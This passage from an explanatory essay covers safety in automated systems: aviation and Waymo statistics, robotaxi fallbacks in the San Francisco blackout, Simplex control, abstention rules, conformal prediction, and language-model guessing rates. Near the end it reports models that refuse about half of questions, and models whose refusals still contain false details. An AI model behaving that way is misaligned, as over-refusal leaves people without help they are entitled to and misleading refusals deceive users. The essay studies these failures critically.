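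Holbrook and his colleagues also tried a more informative method. They took recorded data from 1,000 flights, half of which had exceeded a speed limit at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to find earlier conditions that predicted the excess speed. Then they looked for flights that showed the same warning signs but stayed within the limit. On one, the pilot had reset the selected speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. This comes much closer to observing a rescue, although going slightly too fast is much less serious than crashing, and an autopilot might have made the same corrections.

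More such data may come from American Airlines and Southwest Airlines, which now have teams that collect data on how crews cope, according to Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how much pilots contribute to safety in one kind of emergency, an approach that avoids lumping trivial faults together with dangerous ones.

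### Leveson's criticism of Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-edited resilience engineering's founding book, but in *Safety III* (2020) she calls Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward". Hollnagel had written that standard risk assessment assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replied that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed this.

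She also objects that "going right" can mean almost anything. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant that meets its daily quota while releasing toxic chemicals. More can go right at such a plant while more also goes wrong. She wants engineers to start from *hazards*, the states of a system that can lead to a loss, and design them out where possible. If hospital staff sometimes attach a tube to the wrong line, the best remedy is to use connectors that won't fit the wrong line, which is more effective than asking the staff to be careful.

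Leveson's most serious point is that success makes people overconfident. The 2013 report gives a good example. Airlines generally tell pilots to break off an approach if the airplane is not stable, for instance because it is too fast. The observers found that 87 percent of unstable approaches ended in a normal landing, and another 10 percent in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Crews broke off only 3 percent of them, and exceeded some limit while climbing away in 98 percent of those cases. A pilot who learned only from outcomes would conclude that landing is better than breaking off.

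Leveson writes that designers should let people be flexible and handle unexpected events, so she is not advocating their removal. She disagrees with resilience researchers about how far a design may depend on their adapting. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) explains that Leveson considers it dangerous to rely on human adaptation for safety, whereas resilience engineers consider this reliance inevitable because complex systems are messy.

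Supporters of Safety-II have partial answers. Holbrook and colleagues present Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and recommend studying failures as well as successes. But their own summary of Safety-I includes the belief that procedures are "complete and correct", which is the kind of caricature Leveson complains about. Provan (2019) gives organizations the more definite task of guiding how workers adapt, which at least allows for adaptations that go badly. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, from a Danish patient-safety site, points out that Leveson's methods have roots in the Second World War. Their age is not an argument against them, and Leveson herself says they are not new.

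Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, defends Safety-I in health care on different grounds, arguing that its principles are sound even where people apply them poorly. That seems right, and Leveson is also right that a count of good outcomes cannot show which practices are safe. But engineers can design out only the hazards that somebody has identified. Leveson agrees that they cannot foresee everything, so some person or machine will still have to deal with the hazards they miss.

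### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has evidence that aviation lacks, because its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* on an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Crashes per mile already reflect the crashes that either kind of driver avoided, so nobody has to estimate the number of rescues.

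Waymo produced the comparison itself, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. In earlier analyses, its researchers estimated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for the areas where its cars drive. They adjusted it for the mix of streets and for injury crashes that never reach the police. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human rate, but it can't explain a gap of this size. If the researchers assumed that a third of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and in fact none do, the benchmark would fall from 100 crashes to 67, and Waymo's 18 would still be 73 percent fewer.

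The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is fair if robotaxis replace an average mix of drivers, but a sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat. An airline crew would be harder still, with two trained professionals in a system that has one accident in about 629,000 flights. Waymo's result is therefore weak evidence about removing pilots. It also cannot establish whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

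Waymo still has a few people on call to answer its cars' requests. It withholds figures about these remote agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 82 percent depends on them. The comparison with cars that have a person at the wheel is strong evidence that a car can be safer without a driver, but it does not show how safe the same car would be if nobody answered its requests.

### Comparing whole systems by type of event

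A single average can also hide the events where people matter most. The numbers in this table are invented, but they add up to Waymo's 82 percent.

| Type of event | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with automated cars and remote help |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, such as a car braking ahead | 95 | 8 |
| Unusual, such as traffic signals without power | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

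Replacing the drivers would clearly be worthwhile, even though the automated cars have twice as many crashes in unusual events. But the crash total would be much worse in a week when the power failed across the city. A company that knew its cars' crash figures for both ordinary driving and unusual events could keep more remote agents on duty during such a week, or take its cars off the road.

A useful test would compare at least three arrangements on the same events: people with little automation, automation alone, and the two together. Airlines would have to run it in a simulator rather than on passenger flights. When speed probes freeze, the BEA's simulation of flight 447 suggests that the best first response is to leave the stick alone. If both engines failed over a city, automation alone might do much worse than a crew. If results like these held up, designers could assign each kind of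 event to whichever arrangement handled it best.

Bainbridge's warning about fading skills also applies to that plan, because a simulator test of today's crews will overestimate what later, less practiced crews can do. The 2013 working group heard worries about fading hand-flying skills from almost every group it interviewed, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on how well their pilots fly by hand.

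## Fallback modes and graceful degradation

A *fallback mode* is a simpler way of operating that a system switches to when its normal mode is unavailable. A stopped escalator, for example, still works as a staircase. Most machines need more planning than an escalator does to degrade gracefully. If designers assign different kinds of events to different controllers, control may have to pass from one to another in the middle of an emergency.

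### Voting among copies

Some fallbacks are almost unnoticeable. For example, three computers may calculate the same command while a voter compares their results. If one result is an outlier, the voter rejects it and the system continues with the other two computers, losing only its spare. An A330 similarly rejects an outlier among its three airspeed readings.

Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail is

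3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million.

If 1 percent of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, the risk rises to about 13 in a million, and the shared cause accounts for most of that risk. The three airspeed probes on flight 447 failed together in this way.

Writing the software separately for each computer helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Voting also stops working when only two copies remain and they disagree, because there is no majority.

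### Giving up functions in steps

A system that has permanently lost a part can drop the functions that depend on it and keep the rest. The Airbus control laws work this way. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes similar proposals for cars, such as restricting where a damaged vehicle can operate or driving more slowly in freezing conditions. When a sensor, a power supply or a computer is lost, the system steps down and gives up some performance or protection.

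Ten functions that can fail separately produce 1,024 possible combinations of working and broken functions, more than any operator could learn. Designers therefore group these combinations into a few levels, and sometimes switch off functions that still work. Even then, problems can arise if the operator keeps acting as if the system were at a higher level. Regulators have also paid little attention to the intermediate levels. Kröger and Brettin found that the rules for automated vehicles don't specify what to do after a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply.

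### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Unlike voting and stepping down, the Simplex architecture does not require the system to detect that something has failed. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It lets a complex controller that nobody can fully verify run a machine by pairing it with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them.

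The engineers first calculate the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Many times a second, the decision module checks whether the complex controller could take the machine out of that region before the next check. If it could, the simple controller takes over. This doesn't require diagnosing a fault in the complex controller, or even detecting one.

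Suppose an automated truck is heading for a wall at 10 meters per second. The complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the module checks every tenth of a second. At worst, the truck accelerates until the next check, moving 1.01 meters closer and reaching 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10.4 meters to stop. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller when the wall is about 11.4 meters away. At greater distances, no mistake by the complex controller can cause a crash before the next check.

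This guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are right. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the truck hits the wall at 7.2 m/s, even though the module switched on time. The engineers could assume wet roads all year, but then the module would have to switch at 21.8 meters, and the truck would often brake unnecessarily in dry weather. The guarantee would also fail if the sensor measured the distance to the wall incorrectly, because the module relies on that measurement.

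Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. The aircraft pairs sophisticated flight-control software with a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

### Why switching causes a jolt

A backup controller may be perfectly sound and still take over badly. Many controllers, including cruise controls, use a rule like

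throttle = K × e + I

where *e* is how far the car is below its target speed and *I* is a running total that grows while the car is too slow and shrinks while it is too fast. On a long hill, *I* settles at whatever value holds the speed.

Suppose the car is climbing at its target speed with the throttle 60 percent open when the main controller fails. The backup uses the same rule, but it has been idle, so its *I* is zero. The error is also zero, so the backup closes the throttle. The car lurches and slows down until *I* has built up.

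Leaving the backup running in the background can be just as bad. If its speed sensor reads 1 mph lower than the main controller's, it measures an error that it can't correct. If *I* grows by one percentage point per second for each mph of error, the backup's output will reach full throttle within two minutes.

*Bumpless transfer* prevents the jolt by setting the backup's *I* at the moment of switching, so that its first command equals the last command from the main controller:

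I = current throttle − K × e

If the car is 1 mph too slow and K is 5 percent per mph, *I* becomes 60 − 5 = 55, and the throttle stays at 60 percent. The backup then adjusts the throttle gradually.

The method assumes that the last command was a good one. If the main controller failed by commanding full throttle, a smooth transfer would start the backup at full throttle. Designers can instead start the backup from the last command they trust, which jolts the car, or blend from the bad command to the trusted one over about a second, which keeps the bad command in effect a little longer.

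Handing over to a person is harder, because a pilot has no integral term *I* to set. The captain of China Airlines flight 006, for example, had no sense of how much correction the autopilot had been holding when he disconnected it. *Bumpless Reengagement Using Shared Control between Human Pilot and Adaptive Autopilot*, by Amir Farjadian, Anuradha Annaswamy and David Woods, proposes a design in which the pilot and autopilot share control, and the capacity for maneuver left in the control surfaces guides the handover. In simulated anomalies, this gave a smoother recovery than an abrupt handover. But the simulations represented the pilot with equations that didn't account for the effects of being startled.

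### Stopping as a fallback

Unlike an airplane, which has to keep flying after a failure, a car can usually stop. Developers of automated vehicles call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A fault, a change in conditions or the edge of the operational design domain can trigger the stop, which cuts the passengers' trip short.

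Where the car should stop depends on the road and the fault. In the examples in BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor stops immediately. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 possible reasons for such a maneuver, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and violent passengers. They stress that the result is only the least risky state available and may not be safe.

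The wrong fallback maneuver can make a crash worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the harms of stopping, but the car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was.

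Their other cases fit the argument better. Around ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the road. In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance. These are public reports of failures, so they can't show how often a stop causes trouble.

Stopping also creates work for someone else. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard under which a vehicle may resume operation after such a stop only if a human is involved. A remote worker can easily handle one stopped car.

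### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, its cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases they also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer.

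This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 percent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently mistaking stops for cars. Not all the stops involved dark signals, since some of the cars were stuck in traffic.

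The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most of them could handle a dark intersection. But SFCTA reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026.

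Such a system can quickly become overloaded. In a hypothetical fleet, 600 cars share 20 remote workers, who take 30 seconds to answer each request and so can handle 40 requests a minute between them. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet then makes about 30 requests a minute, and only about 15 cars are stopped at any moment.

In a blackout, each car asks for help once per five minutes of driving. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would send 120 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 40. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the system settles when 200 cars are driving and sending 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stopped, for an average of ten minutes each. A fourfold increase in how often each car asks for help while driving therefore raises the number of stopped cars from about 15 to 400.

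| Arrangement during the blackout | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|
| 20 workers, one request per 5 minutes of driving | 400 |
| 40 workers, one request per 5 minutes of driving | 200 |
| 20 workers, one request per 20 minutes of driving | about 15 |

Doubling the staff helps much less than restoring the normal rate of requests. The real situation could be worse than the model, because stopped cars block other cars. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free the cars in a particular order. Smith also speculated that poor handling of the queue had made the delays longer than the shortage of workers alone would explain. Waymo has not published the data needed to check this.

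Waiting for an answer is a sensible precaution when one car's software is uncertain, but it failed here because the blackout made hundreds of cars wait for the same reason. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although a rule that keeps a car waiting in an intersection is also part of the design.

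### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the commission that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the model above, reducing requests is more effective than responding to them sooner.

Both changes address blackouts, but something else may disable many cars at once next time. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm that flooded the city's streets, and paused service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled. Reducing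 the fleet early is a more general precaution than either change because it limits how many cars can need help at once, whatever the cause.

A lost connection could stop a whole fleet even when the streets are normal. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road. Police suspected a system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites the engineering professor Zhu Xichan, who thinks the cars probably lost contact with the company's central system. He said they should ideally have been able to pull over by themselves.

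Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car can reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it may belong in level 3. In *ADS* (2026), the industry body SAE raised a related problem with draft United Nations rules, which did not require a company to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place.

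California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These rules would have helped the city official who was on hold for 53 minutes. But an order to leave does little good if other stopped cars have boxed the car in.

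### All or nothing, or switching between modes

Some researchers think designers should avoid relying on a person to take over when automation fails. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose the *cliff-edge principle*, under which people keep control of a task until automation can take it over completely and with perfect reliability. The "cliff" is the direct jump from human control to full automation. Young and Stanton make an exception for limited subtasks such as stability control, which a car can perform without taking the driver out of the loop.

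Young and Stanton build on Bainbridge's argument and consider almost-full automation the most troublesome kind, because people come to rely on it. Their paper is a short review of earlier research.

One objection to waiting for perfect automation is that more people could die in the meantime. Young and Stanton cite a model in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that designers can use the same technology to help drivers. Instead of using the sensors in adaptive cruise control to control the car's speed, for example, designers could use them to warn a driver who is following too closely.

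This is a good answer for a car that needs an attentive driver, but a weaker one for robotaxis. Requiring perfect reliability would have kept Waymo's cars off the road despite their much lower rate of injury crashes. A more reasonable standard would compare the automation, including its fallbacks, with the people it replaces. The principle does identify a weakness in Waymo's service, which had no drivers but still depended on people at some dark intersections.

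Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, take nearly the opposite view. For AI in power grids, transport and other infrastructure, they propose four modes and expect systems to switch between them or use several at once:

| Mode | What people do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Predictive maintenance |
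| Human in the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Managing a large, unexpected crisis |

They argue that AI may fail when events fall outside its assumptions, whereas people are better at interpreting a strange situation and weighing competing values. But they acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgment in a crisis, which is when their scheme gives people the most responsibility.

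The proposal is conceptual and untested. It leaves out much of what makes switching hard, including what measurement should trigger a change of mode and how a supervisor who has been watching a quiet screen would catch up. Waymo's confirmation requests put a human in the loop, and the blackout shows what can happen when too many decisions need approval at the same time. A grid operator that adopted the scheme would need to know how many approvals its staff could handle in an hour and what the system should do with the rest.

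### Breaking things on purpose

A fallback may sit unused for years, so its faults can go unnoticed. Engineers look for them with *fault injection*, deliberately causing a failure and observing the response. They define normal operation, predict what the fallback will do, introduce the fault on a small scale, and stop if the effects spread. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

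The same approach works for the designs above. A tester can feed false values to two of three voting computers, make a Simplex controller accelerate toward a wall, or cut a robotaxi's connection on a closed track. To test for a jolt, the tester should force the switch to the backup on a hill as well as on a flat road, because a backup that starts with *I* at zero may cause no noticeable jolt where little throttle is needed.

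A fallback can pass many tests and still be unreliable. One that fails one time in 100 would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5 percent of the time. Testers also usually introduce only one fault at a time. At the hospital that lost its computers for 67 hours, a test that disabled one piece of hardware might have exposed the forgotten software, but only if the engineers had also restarted the whole system.

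Fallbacks are also hard to test at scale. Waymo's had worked in earlier, smaller outages, and cutting the power to one intersection would not have revealed the queue of requests to remote staff. A company can simulate a citywide blackout or send its remote staff a flood of artificial requests, but it can hardly cut the power to a third of a city as a test.

Injecting faults into a working system can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The operators had disabled several safety systems for the test. Netflix can experiment on its live service because a failed server may interrupt a film but is unlikely to hurt anyone. For a reactor or an airliner, most of this testing has to happen in a simulator.

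## Automation that detects and reports its own limits

A fallback helps only if something triggers it. When automation controls a throttle or an aileron, a display of controller effort can warn that it is nearing its limit, because the designers know how far each can move. A program that gives answers has no such physical limit, so its designers need other ways to detect the edge of its competence envelope.

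Imagine a program that looks at photographs of spots on the skin and labels each one a mole, a wart or a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer. It should pass a photograph to a doctor in at least three situations, and each requires a different check:

- The photograph is too blurred to use. The program can catch this by *checking that its inputs are valid*. MYCIN did so when it returned "unrecognized response", and an A330 does so when it compares its three airspeeds.
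- The photograph is sharp, but the spot could be a mole or a melanoma. To catch this, the program has to *estimate its confidence* in the answer.
- The photograph is a sharp picture of a tick. None of the labels is right, so the program has to *recognize a case unlike any it has seen*.

A case can pass the first two checks and still need the third. For example, the picture of the tick is a valid file, and the program may label it a mole with very high confidence.

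### Chow's rule

*Abstention* is a system's choice to give no answer, or to pass the case to a person, when it is unsure. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for making this choice. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a doctor's time costs 0.2 on the same scale. If the program has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so it should answer only if

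1 − p ≤ 0.2, or p ≥ 0.8.

At 90 percent confidence, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the loss from asking. At 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.4, and the program should ask. If some errors are worse than others, the program should multiply the loss from each error by its probability. For example, if missing a melanoma has a loss of 10, a program that assigns 97 percent probability to a mole and 3 percent to melanoma should still ask, because answering "mole" has an expected loss of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, which is more than the loss from asking.

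Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases the system passes on. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80 to 81 percent sends another 100 photographs to a doctor. The program's confidence in each label was about 80 percent, so about 20 of the labels would have been wrong. By adding up the expected errors from such steps, a hospital could estimate the program's errors without checking any diagnoses.

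All this requires accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. They are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). One partial remedy, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), is to set a separate threshold for each label. Another, in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), is to estimate only whether a probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent, the program doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent.

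None of this helps with the tick. Many programs give each label a score, raise *e* to the power of each score, and divide by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. If the tick scores 6 as a mole, 2 as a wart and 1 as a melanoma, the probability of a mole comes to

403.4 ÷ (403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 97.6 percent.

Under Chow's rule, the program then answers, because the expected loss from answering is 0.024 and the loss from asking is 0.2. The actual loss is 1, because the right answer was not among the labels.

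A program's confidence can even rise as cases become less like those it learned from. Suppose a program has learned from skin spots up to 10 millimeters wide that larger ones are more often melanomas. It gives a 6-millimeter spot even odds of being a melanoma and multiplies those odds by *e* for every additional two millimeters. A 10-millimeter spot then gets an 88 percent probability of melanoma, and a harmless 60-millimeter birthmark gets more than 99.999999 percent.

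### Conformal prediction

With *conformal prediction*, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward, a program gives a list of labels instead of just one. The list should include the right label in, say, 90 percent of cases, and this guarantee holds even when the program's probabilities are poor.

An engineer takes 99 photographs that doctors have already diagnosed and that the program was not trained on. For each one, the engineer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct label, and then finds the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. For a new photograph, the program lists every label with a score of 0.7 or less, which is a probability of at least 0.3. If it gives 0.6 to mole, 0.35 to melanoma and 0.05 to wart, the list is "mole or melanoma", and the case goes to a doctor.

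The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of falling in the first 90, and whenever it does, the correct label is on the list. The guarantee holds even for a bad program, though a bad program produces longer lists.

But the 90 percent is an average over all cases. If nine photographs in ten are of common spots and the lists cover 95 percent of those, they could cover only 45 percent of the rest and still average 90. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the lists miss ticks. The program's list for the tick above would contain only "mole", so it would look the same as a confident, correct answer.

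The argument also assumes *exchangeable* data, meaning that every order of the 100 photographs is equally likely, so nothing about the new one marks it as new. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the hospital starts accepting pictures from cheap phones, the correct labels may get much lower probabilities than before, and the lists may include them only 60 percent of the time. This drop may not be visible in the lists. Statisticians can correct for a shift whose form they know. They can also lengthen the lists after a run of misses, but only if someone finds out the correct diagnoses fairly soon.

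### False alarms about unfamiliar cases

Another approach is to add a detector that measures how far each photograph is from the ones the program learned from and sounds an alarm when the distance is unusually large. The engineer can use the argument about ranks to limit false alarms. If the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of 99 distances, no more than 5 percent of familiar photographs will set off the alarm. But this does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar photographs.

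Suppose it catches 95 percent of them, and 1 photograph in 1,000 lies outside the program's envelope. Among 100,000 photographs, the results would be:

| | Outside the envelope | Inside the envelope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the detector's 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 54. Catching all 100 unfamiliar cases would raise that only to about 1 in 51. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the alarms correct.

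Chow's reasoning also applies to whether a doctor should follow up an alarm. If reviewing a photograph is 0.2 times as bad as an ordinary wrong label, and one review in 54 finds an unfamiliar case, then finding each case takes 54 reviews on average, which together are about as bad as 11 wrong labels. Following up the alarms is therefore worthwhile only if missing an unfamiliar case is at least about 11 times as bad as an ordinary wrong label.

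The alarms become more useful when conditions change. If 20 percent of photographs suddenly fall outside the envelope, 83 percent of the alarms are correct. The share of photographs that trigger an alarm rises from about 5 percent to 23 percent. A hospital can notice that jump even if its staff have learned to distrust individual alarms. The alert that Waymo added after the San Francisco blackout works similarly.

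### How often current models guess

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer questions and make mistakes on almost any subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. The test had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models could not search for answers and were instructed to answer only if confident. Another model graded each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

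The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, reports what it calls a hallucination rate. "Guessing rate" describes it better, because it is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right:

guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model ranked on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, has a rate of about 69 percent, derived from its other scores. The table shows roughly what these rates mean for 1,000 questions.

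| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |

A model with a guessing rate of 50 percent can still get most of its answers right. About 175 of Opus 5.5's 825 answers, or 21 percent, are wrong. A model can also have a low rate without being accurate. Argon guesses least and also gets the fewest questions right, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an older version of the test, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

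Which model is best therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If there is no penalty, Fable 5.1 is the best of the four. If each wrong answer cancels one correct answer, as in the company's own net score, Carbon is ahead. If each cancels four, Carbon and Argon are tied, and both Claude models would score higher by declining every question.

Models have become better at reporting their own limits, though not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 50 percent on the current version of the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often.

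The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15 percent before Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Other tests give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent within hours of the model's announcement. OpenAI said its corrections reflected its best estimate of the model's performance.

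Models can also decline too much, or decline and still mislead. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two older models that each gave acceptable answers to 38.8 percent of questions. One declined about 31 percent and gave false answers to 30 percent, while the other declined under 3 percent and gave false answers to 59 percent. But several models in the study declined about half of all questions, which makes them much less useful. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. Of the 64 responses the researchers read in which a model had declined to answer, 11 still contained false information, usually related details that a reader might not think to check.

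### Why training rewards guessing

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose training methods by such scores will end up with models that guess. Live in the Future, a technology site, reported that the team published the argument in Nature in April 2026.

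Tests can correct this by subtracting points. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing pays on average only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k).

With k = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50 percent. With k = 4, the threshold is 80 percent, as in the example of Chow's rule.

Artificial Analysis now also counts avoiding guesses in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10 percent and avoiding guesses a weight of 5 percent. For a model with Carbon's scores, an extra guess would raise the total only if it had better than about a 58 percent chance of being right.

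Kalai and colleagues also traced some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, no pattern can help a model work out a stranger's birthday. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at that stage to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning is closely related to the Good–Turing estimate, which also counts things seen once.

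The argument explains why a model that has to answer will make mistakes, but a model can also decline to answer instead of guessing. Argon's guessing rate of 4 percent shows that a developer can train a capable model to do so. Argon is less accurate than its rivals, which may be partly due to this training, although Carbon recovered most of the lost accuracy while its guessing rate stayed low.

### Whether warnings improve people's decisions

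A warning still has to change what somebody does. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in a flight simulator with a program that advised pilots on icing. Some pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall, while others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. Those who saw the updated estimate had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a wrong response to the ice. This is encouraging because the estimate changed how pilots flew as well as how much they said they trusted the program.

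The wording a system uses to express uncertainty can also affect how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI system. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect.

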